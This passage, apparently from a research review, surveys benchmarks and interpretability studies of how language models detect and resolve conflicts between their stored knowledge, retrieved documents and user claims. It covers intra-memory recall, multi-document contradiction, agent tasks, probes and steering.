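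### When memory holds two accounts

Training text contains two accounts of some facts, but Wang and colleagues treated a model's first answer as its only stored knowledge of a fact. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested whether models can recall both accounts. They searched web pages of a kind that developers usually filter out of training data for pairs that disagree about the same fact. They kept a disagreement only if independent, authoritative sources supported each side. One question is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which sources report as either 26 or 27 August 1910.

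The test has 1,094 questions, and the models answered without documents or search. The best of the 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 50.4% and GPT-5.5 for 50.2%. These three rarely failed completely (2% to 3% of questions), so in nearly all the remaining cases they gave only one account.

This is a test of intra-memory conflict, and it measures recall more than noticing. It is still relevant to detection, because a model that recalls only 26 August will treat a document that gives 27 August as contradicting its knowledge, even if its training text contained both dates. A model may also omit an account because it judged that account mistaken, and the scores can't distinguish this from forgetting. The grading penalises made-up answers, but every question has two accounts, so the test can't show how often a model would invent a dispute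 about a settled fact.

Models gave both accounts more often when the rarer one appeared in more documents. When that number was one standard deviation higher, the share of complete answers was 15.1 percentage points higher. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so Pan and colleagues counted documents in a public collection instead, and the result is only an association. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol reason before answering raised its rate of complete answers by 14.0 points, but reasoning slightly lowered the rates of the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. For 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave both accounts.

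### Comparing documents with each other

Other tests include both sides of the conflict in the prompt, so in principle the model needs no stored knowledge to notice it. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) gave models whole sets of documents, like those a search would return, and asked whether anything in them conflicted. Checking every pair separately would be slow, since 20 documents make 190 pairs. Of the 1,867 sets, 37.5% contained no planted contradiction, so the test also counts false alarms.

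Claude 3 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning had the best results. It detected 56.6% of the contradictions, and 95.1% of the contradictions it reported were real. Every model missed many more contradictions than it falsely reported. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Llama 3.3 70B's detection rate, however, from 53.5% to 19.8%.

Contradictions between two documents were the easiest to find. Claude 3 Sonnet detected 83% of them but only about 45% of those within a single document. A third type involves three documents. For example, one document states that the Smiths always spend their winter holiday in the tropics, another that they ski every winter, and the third that they take only one holiday a year. The first two statements conflict only if the third is true. Two human annotators recognised a conflict in only 17 of 40 examples of this type. Gokul and colleagues take this as a sign that the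 contradictions are subtle, but it may equally mean that some of the generated sets contain no contradiction, and that models were right to report none in those sets.

In *MAGIC*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) used a knowledge graph to control how many reasoning steps a contradiction requires. They took small groups of linked triples from Wikidata5M, which has about 20 million triples, and had OpenAI's o3-mini write new triples that contradicted one or more of them. Researchers removed trivial or incoherent results. GPT-4o-mini then turned the original and altered groups into two short passages.

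In a one-step conflict, two passages contradict each other directly. For example, according to one passage, the territory of Hastings, New Brunswick, overlaps with Kings County, and according to the other, it doesn't. A multi-step conflict appears only when the reader combines facts. In one such pair, the first passage places the Staroye Kryukovo district in Moscow, while the second places it in Odintsovo, which borders Moscow.

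The test has 1,080 pairs of passages, each with one to four conflicts. The models were prompted to ignore their stored knowledge, list every conflict, and quote a sentence from each passage. A model got credit for localisation only if it correctly identified every conflict in the pair. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model detected a conflict and located all of them.

| Model | All pairs: detected | All pairs: located | One conflict, one step: detected | Located | One conflict, several steps: detected | Located |
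|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.6 | 55.0 | 85.6 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.9 | 37.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 31.8 |
| o1 | 68.1 | 49.7 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 36.0 | 30.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.3 | 42.5 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 41.0 | 33.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.9 | 17.4 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 12.6 |

These models are now several generations old, so the gap between one-step and multi-step conflicts is more informative than the scores themselves. Llama's scores are especially hard to interpret because it gave no usable response in 47.4% of its runs, and the scores appear to cover only the other runs.

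The most surprising result is for o1, a reasoning model, which detected 87.0% of single one-step conflicts but only 36.0% of multi-step ones. Lee and colleagues report that it often answered "no conflict" in ambiguous cases. Their example sets "A consists of B" against "A has C" and "B is not part of C". These statements can all be true, since a university can have a chemistry department and a law school without the department being part of the school. The Moscow example also depends on an unstated assumption, that neighbouring areas can't share a district. Some of o1's recorded misses may therefore be correct answers.

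In a small trial, three people reviewed 20 pairs each and detected a conflict in 92.5% of cases, which suggests that most of the pairs read as contradictory. But every pair in the test contains a planted conflict, so the test can't measure how often models or people report a conflict where there is none.

The test measures conflict between documents, but stored knowledge seems to affect the results. GPT-4o-mini and Llama detected slightly more conflicts when their stored knowledge included the original fact, despite instructions to ignore stored knowledge. Sun, Bai and Dredze also found that stored knowledge influenced models' answers when they told the models to answer only from a passage.

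### Why locating a contradiction is harder

Detection and localisation scores differ partly because of how they are calculated. A model that finds one of four conflicts has detected that the passages disagree, but it gets credit for localisation only if it finds all four. GPT-4o-mini located a single one-step conflict in 78.9% of pairs. If it found each conflict independently at that rate, it would find all four in about 39% of pairs. In pairs with four one-step conflicts, it found all four in 44% and detected a disagreement in 98%. Adding conflicts therefore raises the detection score and lowers the localisation score, even if the model's ability to find any one conflict stays the same.

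With a single conflict, detection scores can exceed localisation scores for another reason, which is that a model can report a conflict without having found the real one. Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a conflict in 67.8% of the pairs with one direct conflict but pointed to the right place in only 48.1%. In the other cases it reported, it had misread something or objected to a harmless difference, but its answer still counted as a correct detection because every pair contains a conflict. On a test without harmless pairs, the localisation score is probably the better measure of how often a model noticed the contradiction. For o1, the two scores were almost the same on single one-step conflicts (87.0% detected, 86.5% located).

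Multi-step conflicts are also harder to locate because no single sentence creates the conflict. The contradiction about the Moscow district depends on two facts in the second passage, but the required format allowed only one sentence from each passage. Both scores fell as the passages got longer, and the localisation score fell faster.

Telling models what kind of contradiction to look for helps some of them. When Gokul and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B whether the conflict lay within one document or across two or three, the overlap between the documents it named and the correct ones rose from 0.55 to 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. The same hint made Claude 3 Sonnet slightly worse when it reasoned step by step.

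### Noticing without being told to look

In all their tests, Wang, Gokul and Lee and their colleagues asked models about conflicts, which users rarely do. In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) compared models' answers with and without a warning about conflicts. Their dataset, WhoQA, has 5,152 questions about people and things that share a name. For example, one question is about the occupation of George Washington, and the supporting Wikipedia texts describe a US president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. A model has to give every answer that the texts support, and each question has between two and eight.

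Each of the 11 models answered at least 91.8% of questions correctly when given one text at a time. The table shows the results for three of them when given all the texts together.

| Model | One text at a time | All texts, no warning | All texts, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.9% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9% | 28.2% | 66.8% |

Most models did much better with the warning, so many of the failures without it happened because the models didn't treat the differences as something to report. Qwen1.5 72B often picked one person and left out the rest. But the prompt with the warning also included worked examples, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

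WhoQA can give a reply a score of zero even when the model noticed the conflict. Pham and colleagues read up to 100 of each model's replies that contained none of the right answers. In 99% of the GPT-3.5 replies they read, the model had declined to answer, often explaining that several people had the same name and asking which one the user meant. Many users would prefer that response to a list of eight people. The texts also don't really contradict each other, since they describe different people. WhoQA measures how models handle differences between documents, and its questions with a single text check reading ability, not whether models report conflicts that don't exist.

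Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KC-Bench*, moved the test to agents, models that can look things up and take actions through software tools. Each of the 238 tasks is a conversation in which a second model plays the user. The agent's instructions tell it to check facts, identities and records before acting, but not that the task contains a conflict. The tasks have three levels, each with a different type of conflict:

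- At the first level (71 tasks), the user's request rests on a false belief, so the conflict is with the model's parametric knowledge. In one task, the user wants the import tariff on sushi and believes that sushi comes from Korea.
- At the second level (93 tasks), an online shop's customer gives an email address that matches an account and a name that doesn't. The conflict is between the user and an explicit store.
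- At the third level (74 tasks), a personal assistant finds records that disagree, such as an old phone number and a current one, and the user asks for the old one. The conflict is within the explicit store.

An agent succeeds if it explicitly identifies the conflict and never reveals or changes protected data. The table gives success rates after human checking.

| Model | False belief | Mismatched identity | Conflicting records |
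|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.6% | 38.0% | 67.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53.5% | 62.0% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.7% | 19.4% | 37.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.1% | 73.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.9% | 50.5% | 62.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 38.0% | 46.2% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18.3% | 65.2% | 69.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.5% | 11.8% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% | 50.5% | 79.7% |

No model did well at all three levels. Gemini 3 Flash had the best score on conflicting records and the worst on false beliefs. Each model tried each task once, so scores near the middle of the range could be off by 10 to 12 points, and small differences in the table mean little. But a single model's scores often differ from each other by much more than that. Noticing that a record is out of date and challenging a user's mistake appear to be largely separate abilities, or at least separate habits. None of the nine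 models is among the strongest now available.

Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason agents fail when a user holds a false belief. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on 27 tasks about the birthplaces of historical figures, succeeding in seven. Agents began to reason correctly only when the simulated user sounded less certain of the wrong birthplace, so the agents probably had the right one stored.

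In a different failure, involving conflicting records, GPT-5.1 recognised that a phone number marked "Not in Use" had expired but used it anyway after the user insisted. Because KC-Bench gives one score for the whole task, such failures to resolve a detected contradiction make its success rates lower than the true detection rates by an unknown amount.

How often the models noticed a mismatched identity did not depend on whether the false name resembled the real one, or on whether the customer had one request or three. A simple program that compared the two names would have caught every mismatch, because the researchers had made the names clearly different. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend checking identities with ordinary software instead of the model.

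Every task in KC-Bench contains exactly one conflict, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. An agent that questioned every customer's identity and every stated fact would score well, even though it would be exhausting to use.

Acting on a change can also be harder than keeping track of it. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) tests models on long conversation histories in which a user's preferences and circumstances change, so the conflict is between earlier and later text in the same context. Models such as GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were right 60–70% of the time when they had to recall facts or track changes in preferences, but only 30–50% of the time when they had to choose a reply that fitted the user's latest situation. These scores don't measure how often a model assumes a change that never happened.

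### Naming the cause of a conflict

*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify why documents disagree. The test used CONFLICTS, a benchmark that Cattan and colleagues released in 2025. It has 458 search queries, each with about nine Google results. Experts sorted the queries into five classes: no conflict, complementary answers that can all be right, differing opinions, outdated information and misinformation. The benchmark covers only conflicts between documents, not conflicts between a document and a model's stored knowledge.

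Khatri and colleagues compared Google's Gemini models with 11 decision models. A decision model reads the documents once and returns a probability for each option on a fixed list, without writing any text. The decision models chose the right class for 50.0% to 67.0% of the 406 queries set aside for testing. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3% and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%. Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35.2%. More reasoning didn't help, and Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped to 66.7% when it reasoned for longer.

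The decision models cost at most $0.41 per thousand queries, compared with $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their probabilities also roughly indicated when they were wrong. Khatri and colleagues sent Gemini the quarter of queries on which each decision model was least confident. Eight of the 11 resulting combinations had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from Gemini's alone, at 25–37% of the cost. With only 406 queries, the test could have missed a real loss of a few points.

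Splitting the decision into simpler yes-or-no questions made every decision model less accurate. The model Jev 1.13 tended to answer that opposing opinions could all be correct, so it labelled 89 of 102 differences of opinion as complementary answers. The researchers revised the order of the questions based on Jev's mistakes, but the new order was not significantly better than the single direct question for any model.

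Removing all publication dates, or adding a ranking of the results by date, did not significantly change any decision model's accuracy. Khatri and colleagues think the models recognise outdated pages from their content, for example from words such as "former". If so, they may miss an old page that reads as if it were current, which is when a date would be most useful. The order of the results mattered more than it should have. Shuffling them changed the chosen class for 5.4% to 42.1% of queries, depending on the decision model, although overall accuracy usually stayed about the same.

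The benchmark has only five queries with misinformation, so the researchers made more. They took 96 queries on which the sources agreed and rewrote one result in each to give a plausible wrong answer. They also ran the unaltered version of each query to measure false alarms. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered sets as misinformation and 3.1% of the unaltered ones. Jev 1.13 caught more (66.7%) but raised more false alarms (17.7%). Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate gives 49 points for both models.

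A less demanding measure counts any answer other than "no conflict" as detection. By this measure, Gemini 3.8 Flash detected a conflict in 71.9% of the altered sets, though it gave the wrong cause for some of them, and it falsely reported a conflict in 25.0% of the unaltered sets. Several decision models gave misinformation a higher probability when a false source was present but still ranked another class first, so a lower threshold might catch more false sources.

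Khatri and colleagues also tested whether giving a model the cause of a conflict improves its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each query with no label, with the class it had predicted itself, or with the experts' class. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash then judged whether each answer handled the conflict appropriately. Ideally, both judges would have been other models, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was judging its own answers.

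| Judge | No label | Predicted class | Experts' class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.9% | 91.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.1% | 89.7% | 96.8% |

The correct class helped according to both judges, but the predicted class, which was wrong for almost 40% of queries, helped according to only one. It isn't clear which judge is more reliable, because Gemini 2.5 Flash may favour its own answers but agreed with human annotators more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash did (92% against 87% on 100 answers).

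## Measurements inside the model

When a model follows a false document without comment, it may have failed to detect the conflict, or it may have detected it but not mentioned it. Researchers have therefore examined the numbers a model computes while producing its answer, to test whether they contain a signal of the conflict and whether that signal has any effect.

### Probes and interventions

A language model processes text in a stack of layers (16 in the smallest Llama 3 model, 48 in GPT-2 XL). At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream, and the model converts the final total into probabilities for the next token.

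A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. To build one that detects false claims such as "Néma is the capital of France", researchers would collect prompts that contradict the model's memory and prompts that agree with it, and record the activations at one layer. They would then fit *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are fitted numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability that the prompt contains a conflict. If the probe sorts new prompts better than chance, that layer contains information that distinguishes the two groups. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) reports that such probes can detect a conflict with memory before the model starts writing its answer. Other probes, such as those in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024), are meant to predict whether the answer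 will come from memory or from the context.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the contradiction, such as an unusual place name. Even if it detects the contradiction itself, later layers may not use that part of the activations.

An intervention tests this by changing the activations while the model runs and keeping the prompt the same. Only an intervention can show cause, because nothing else differs between the runs with and without it. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another. If copying them from a run without the Néma sentence changes the answer back to Paris, those activations carried something the answer depended on. In steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push the model in a chosen direction. But a large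 enough change will disrupt any model, so a good experiment also includes random changes of the same size for comparison.

### Conflicts between documents

Yang and colleagues used both methods on ContextConflict, a dataset of 5,781 samples. All its conflicts are between pieces of text in the same prompt, so the results provide little evidence about conflicts between a document and the model's memory.

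Three of its six conflict types have a right answer. In misinformation conflicts, some of the evidence is false. In temporal conflicts, each statement is true at a different date. In inferential conflicts, the contradiction appears only when the reader combines several statements. The other three types, which call for a balanced summary, are opposing perspectives, ambiguity (people or things that share a name), and granularity (answers at different levels of detail, such as a broad diagnosis and a more specific one).

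The table gives accuracy for the first three types and an imbalance score for the others. The imbalance score is 0 if a summary draws equally on every piece of evidence and 100 if it draws on only one.

| Model | Inferential | Misinformation | Temporal | Ambiguity (imbalance) | Granularity (imbalance) | Perspective (imbalance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.3 | 54.6 | 61.9 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 31.0 |
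| gpt-oss-120b | 44.1 | 51.4 | 64.5 | 31.9 | 23.8 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 26.1 | 20.2 | 29.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4 | 38.6 | 65.7 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.4 | 46.0 | 49.7 | 27.7 | 30.3 | 32.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.7 | 51.8 | 63.2 | 39.8 | 21.8 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | 27.5 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 34.4 | 36.9 |

No model got more than 44.3% of the inferential conflicts right. Yang and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning under conflict is a bottleneck even for strong models, though some items are debatable. One item asks whether the conductor Miroslav Venhoda loved music. The evidence provided is that people who write music textbooks are often enthusiasts and that a scholar may study chant for historical reasons. The expected answer is "uncertain", which the instructions allow only if the evidence leads to conflicting conclusions. Both statements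 can be true, so a careful reader might hesitate to choose that answer.

Yang and colleagues paired each conflicting sample with a consistent version and trained a classifier, or probe, at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance of ranking a random conflicting sample above a random consistent one, where 0.5 is guessing. For most conflict types, AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle or late layers. Temporal and ambiguity conflicts became separable earliest, and inferential and misinformation conflicts became separable later. The pattern was similar in gpt-oss-20b. Llama 3.1 8B had the worst accuracy of the seven models, so being able to detect a conflict inside a model evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will answer well.

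The researchers made the twins mostly by removing the conflicting evidence and adding nothing in its place, which weakens this result. An ambiguity sample might describe a musician and a rugby player who are both called Peter Cusack, while its twin describes only one of them. A probe could separate the two by the amount of text or the number of topics. It can't have relied on length everywhere, because it stayed near chance on news articles that cover the same event from different political angles, and those twins had also lost evidence. The news articles disagree through emphasis and choice of facts, without flatly contradicting each other. The probe also did worse on logic puzzles that needed several steps than on contradictions visible from a direct comparison, so the evidence for internal awareness is strongest where the conflict is easiest to see.

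#### The pull of the first document

All seven models drew more heavily on earlier evidence. To measure this, the researchers had a small separate model estimate how much each piece of evidence raised the probability of the finished summary. In ambiguity conflicts, where each sample has about three pieces of evidence, the first piece accounted for 69.0% of the total contribution to Llama 3.1 8B's summaries. The first piece still contributed most (59.0%) after the researchers shuffled the order. The measure agreed with human ratings about as well as two human raters agreed with each other, but that agreement was only moderate (a kappa of about 0.5).

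The preference for the first piece of evidence also appeared in the model's activations. Yang and colleagues gave the model each piece alone and averaged the resulting activations to get a neutral baseline. When they gave it all the pieces together, its activations at every layer were shifted from this baseline towards those for the first piece. The order of two guidelines may therefore affect how a model weighs them before it generates any text.

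The steering correction pushes the activations back toward the neutral centre. Using a fifth of the data, the researchers calculated the average difference between that centre and the activations for the combined evidence, then scaled it to length 1 to get a direction *u*. They added *u* to the activations at each step while the model wrote its answers to the remaining samples: *h* ← *h* + α*u*, with α = 1. For comparison, they tried a second direction that increases reliance on the context as a whole without balancing its parts.

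| Model and steering | Inferential | Misinformation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 24.8 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, towards the context as a whole | 34.2 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, towards the neutral centre | 37.0 | 35.4 | 38.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, none | 35.7 | 51.8 | 63.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, towards the context as a whole | 42.1 | 52.6 | 65.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, towards the neutral centre | 45.7 | 56.0 | 64.1 |

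Steering towards the neutral centre nearly doubled Llama's accuracy on temporal conflicts and raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on inferential conflicts above that of every unsteered model. It also made most of the summaries more balanced, though gpt-oss-20b's summaries of granularity conflicts became slightly less balanced.

Yang and colleagues treat the gains as causal evidence that the preference for early evidence comes from the model's internal representations. The intervention shows that these activations affect accuracy. It is less certain that the gains come from correcting the preference, because the general push towards the context produced 54% to 79% of Llama's gains without correcting for order. The direction *u* may also encode other differences between reading one document and reading several, such as prompt length. Random directions of the same length as *u* would have been a useful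 third comparison.

### Conflicts between the prompt and memory

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts with stored knowledge in programming, where such conflicts arise whenever a library changes after a model's training ends. They asked Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to solve a problem in Python, noted a function that the solution used, and asked again, telling the model that Python had removed that function.

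The models usually used the function anyway, the 8B model in 83% of its replies and the 1B model in 95%. When the statement also named an identical replacement, 14% of the 8B model's programs contained both the old function and the new one. On factual questions, the 8B model kept the stored capital of a country in 99% of cases but accepted a planted Olympic champion in 77%, probably because the capitals appeared far more often in its training data.

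Bae and colleagues then trained probes on the activations at the first token of the reply. When they trained and tested a probe on the same kind of task, its accuracy in the later layers was at least 97% on factual questions and close to 100% on code. The probe seems to have separated prompts with a conflict from prompts without one, although they describe it as predicting which source the answer relies on. The code dataset consists of 234 conflicting and 234 true statements, and labels for the source would be unlikely to split evenly, because the models answered mostly from memory.

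If so, this is the most direct evidence that models internally represent conflicts they don't act on. The 8B model's answers didn't reflect most of the statements about removed functions, yet a probe of its activations identified almost every prompt that contained one. But Bae and colleagues wrote the conflicts from a few templates, so a probe could score well just by recognising phrases such as "has been deprecated".

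Bae and colleagues also tested for a more general representation of conflict by training probes on the factual questions and applying them to code. Accuracy was close to chance (50%) at most layers of all three models. It rose to 80.65% at one layer of the 8B model, which is the paper's headline figure for detection, and to 72.66% at the next. They take this as a sign that a general representation begins to emerge in larger models, but picking the best of dozens of layers inflates the result. At one layer of the 3B model, accuracy was 28%. That is as far from chance as 72% and means that the probe had found a real difference but consistently gave it the wrong label. The models don't seem to encode whatever the two tasks share in a single consistent way.

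Steering along the probe's direction had limited effect. Bae and colleagues measured how often it switched an answer to the intended source, counting only answers that hadn't already used that source. When they applied a direction learned from factual questions to code, the 8B model switched in 12.6% of cases (25.0% when steered towards memory, 9.2% towards the context). The abstract presents 12.6% as an improvement over a random baseline, but the results table gives it as the success rate. Steering within a single task succeeded in 0% to 23% of cases. A feature that a probe can read almost perfectly may therefore have little effect on the answer, at least when researchers steer at one layer.

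### Conflicts within memory

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied models whose weights hold two incompatible facts. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had two biographies that differed in one detail, such as the university they attended. The researchers trained four small models on all the biographies and, for comparison, a clean copy of each model without the second biographies.

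They followed each prediction through the layers with the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. In GPT-2 XL, the predictions of the conflicted model and its clean copy became more certain at the same pace until layer 40. After that, the clean copy's predictions became almost fully certain, while the conflicted model's became less certain as the rival answer gained probability. The other three models also diverged from their clean copies in their final layers. Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar late split for conflicts with the prompt. In the model families they tested, the stored and planted capitals separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

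These measurements show where the competition between the two facts becomes visible, which may not be where the model stores them. The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, so it could miss a conflict that begins there.

To test causation, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou used patching. They copied attention activations from the clean model into the conflicted one and counted how often the answer flipped from the second biography's version to the first's. Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, and it has many heads that work in parallel. In a second test, the researchers amplified the 30 heads that contributed most to the first version of the fact fivefold. They repeated both tests on facts about real people and events. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped.

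| Model | Best single layer: invented people | Best single layer: real subjects | 30 amplified heads: invented people | 30 amplified heads: real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4 | 14.1 | 96.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9 | 42.5 | 91.5 | 57.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.5 | 30.3 | 99.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6 | 27.4 | 83.9 | 48.3 |

Interventions worked best in layers near the end of the network, as the logit lens results had suggested. Every intervention in the table was less effective on real subjects than on invented ones. Invented people appeared only in the biographies, but the model had already been trained on many texts about real people. For real people, fewer attention heads supported just one of the two answers. Experiments with invented facts therefore probably make conflicts look easier to locate and correct than they are.

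The researchers also looked for heads that handle conflicts in general. Patching the heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the cases flipped only 3% to 29% of answers about real subjects. They suggest that a separate group of heads retrieves each fact and that the more strongly activated group determines the answer. A shared mechanism could still exist, because their search was fairly coarse and left out the layers' other main component, the MLP blocks, which earlier research has linked to factual recall.

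### Memory heads and context heads

In a popular explanation of context-memory conflict, some attention heads, called memory heads, promote the stored answer, while others, called context heads, promote the answer in the prompt. The model gives whichever answer is promoted more strongly. If this were right, developers could make a model answer from the documents it is given by switching off its memory heads. This is one of several remedies that aim to favour one source.

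Some evidence suggests that different attention heads handle contextual and stored knowledge. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025) sorts heads into in-context and parametric ones, and finds that modifying either kind can produce specific, predictable behaviour. *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* (2025) traces named entities through the layers with a probe that works for any name in the text. It reports that distinct sets of heads move stored and contextual knowledge between tokens. The contributions of the two sources accumulate from layer to layer when they agree, while some of each remains across the layers when they conflict.

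Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, dispute the division between memory heads and context heads. They found that highly influential heads contribute to both the stored answer and the contextual one at the same time. According to Fouilhé and colleagues' summary of the work, a slight change in the degree of conflict can switch a head from promoting one source to promoting the other. The effects of several interventions also aren't necessarily additive, so switching off two heads that each favour memory may not shift the model twice as far as switching off one.

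These findings may be compatible, because a head's role depends on how researchers measure it. They can trace which heads carry a name from one token to another, or measure which heads raise the probability of the final answer. A head could specialise by the first measure but not the second, and the second matters more for controlling a model. A list of memory heads drawn up on one kind of prompt may not hold for another. That would fit Fouilhé and colleagues' finding that rewording the question shifted the rate at which Qwen3-14B gave stored answers by up to 95 percentage points.

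### Disagreement without direction

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) report results in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* that seem hard to reconcile with internal awareness of conflict. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions on which people often hold false beliefs, such as whether cracking knuckles causes arthritis, with the misconception as the only retrieved text. The model answered 15.0% correctly. They didn't ask the same questions without the text, so we don't know how many of the wrong answers the misconceptions caused.

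This was a deliberate worst case. *IRB* (2026), a benchmark of factual accuracy, finds that when retrieval fails, models that hold the right answer in memory tend to keep it. The benchmark counts retrieval as correct only if it returns all the documents needed, so many of the failures probably involve irrelevant text, which is easier to disregard than a direct falsehood.

Chen and colleagues then had the model work through five steps in writing: state the answer the text implies, state its own answer, compare them, examine the premise on which they differ, and decide. Accuracy on the misconceptions rose to 62.0%. On a separate set of 2,250 questions with altered documents, it rose from 63.0% to 78.1%. With only an instruction to override the text when it contradicts established facts, accuracy on that set was 73.5%. So the model had much of the knowledge it needed. However, when the documents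 were correct, the five steps lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%.

The researchers intervened on the written reasoning but did not measure activations. They inserted the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" and had the model continue from there. Gemini's accuracy dropped from 78.1% to 28.0%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the insertion changed accuracy by no more than 7% in relative terms, although the five steps had improved their scores by 2 to 5 points. The inserted sentence is partly an instruction, so Gemini may only have followed the instruction. For the Claude models, the result suggests that the written comparison of sources had little influence on the answer. A conflict that appears in a model's reasoning may have as little connection to its answer as one that appears only in its activations.

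The 15.0% is compatible with the probe results. No one ran both tests on the same model, and Yang and colleagues' probes compared documents with each other, whereas Gemini had only one. More importantly, a signal that two sources disagree doesn't indicate which is right. Suppose a model's memory and its documents conflict on 100 questions, with the document right on 70 and memory right on 30 (π = 0.7). A perfect probe would flag all 100. But with or without the probe, always following the document would give 70 right answers and always keeping the stored answer would give 30. In decision theory, a signal that is equally strong whichever side is wrong gives no reason to prefer either.

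The text in the misconception test was always wrong, so any prompt that made the model less likely to follow it would have raised the score. When the documents were correct, the same tendency lowered the score by almost 18 points.

A more useful probe would distinguish conflicts in which the document is wrong from those in which the model's memory is wrong. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Bae and colleagues trained such a probe. A model's confidence might help make this distinction, since the models in *ClashEval* gave up their stored answers less often when they had assigned those answers a high probability. But a model can be just as confident in an answer that has become outdated since its training ended.

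## Tracing new facts into reasoning and into the weights

In most of the experiments described so far, the new text was false. When the text corrects an outdated fact, the model should accept the new fact and whatever follows from it.

Suppose a model finished training while Lionel Messi played for FC Barcelona, and a user tells it that Messi now plays for Inter Miami. When the user asks about him, the model names Inter Miami as his club but Barcelona as the city he plays in. Answering the city question takes two steps, from the player to his club and from the club to its city. The model may have used the old club in the first step, or it may have skipped both steps and recalled a direct link between Messi and Barcelona.

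*Untangle the KNOT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with three levels of difficulty, illustrated with Messi's move. The 3,887 simple questions ask for something the document contains, such as Messi's club. The 1,136 explicit questions spell out the reasoning steps, for example by asking which league Messi's club plays in. The 510 implicit questions, such as where Messi lives, require the model to work out the steps itself. The researchers made the documents by taking small networks of well-known facts from Wikidata, swapping one entity for a similar one, and having GPT-3.5 write up the result.

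Most of the assistant models could find the new fact in the document but did much worse when they had to reason with it. On implicit questions, larger models tended to answer directly from memory, probably because they had more stored facts.

KNOT scores only the final answer, so it can't distinguish a model that lacks the fact of where Inter Miami is based from one that reverts to Barcelona. Most of the swapped facts are also false, so a model that doesn't reason from them isn't clearly making a mistake.

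### TRACK: correct facts and their consequences

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, address both problems with a benchmark called TRACK. It uses correct facts and checks in advance which of them each model lacks. It has 500 questions in each of three scenarios:

- WIKI questions link two to six facts from Wikidata as of September 2025. One asks where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born, and a model that still has Rishi Sunak in office must switch to Keir Starmer.
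- CODE questions ask for a Python program that works with stated library versions. A model may use `df.append`, a function that the pandas library has dropped, instead of `pd.concat`.
- MATH questions are standard problems, and the required facts are steps in the solution, such as the length of one side of a triangle.

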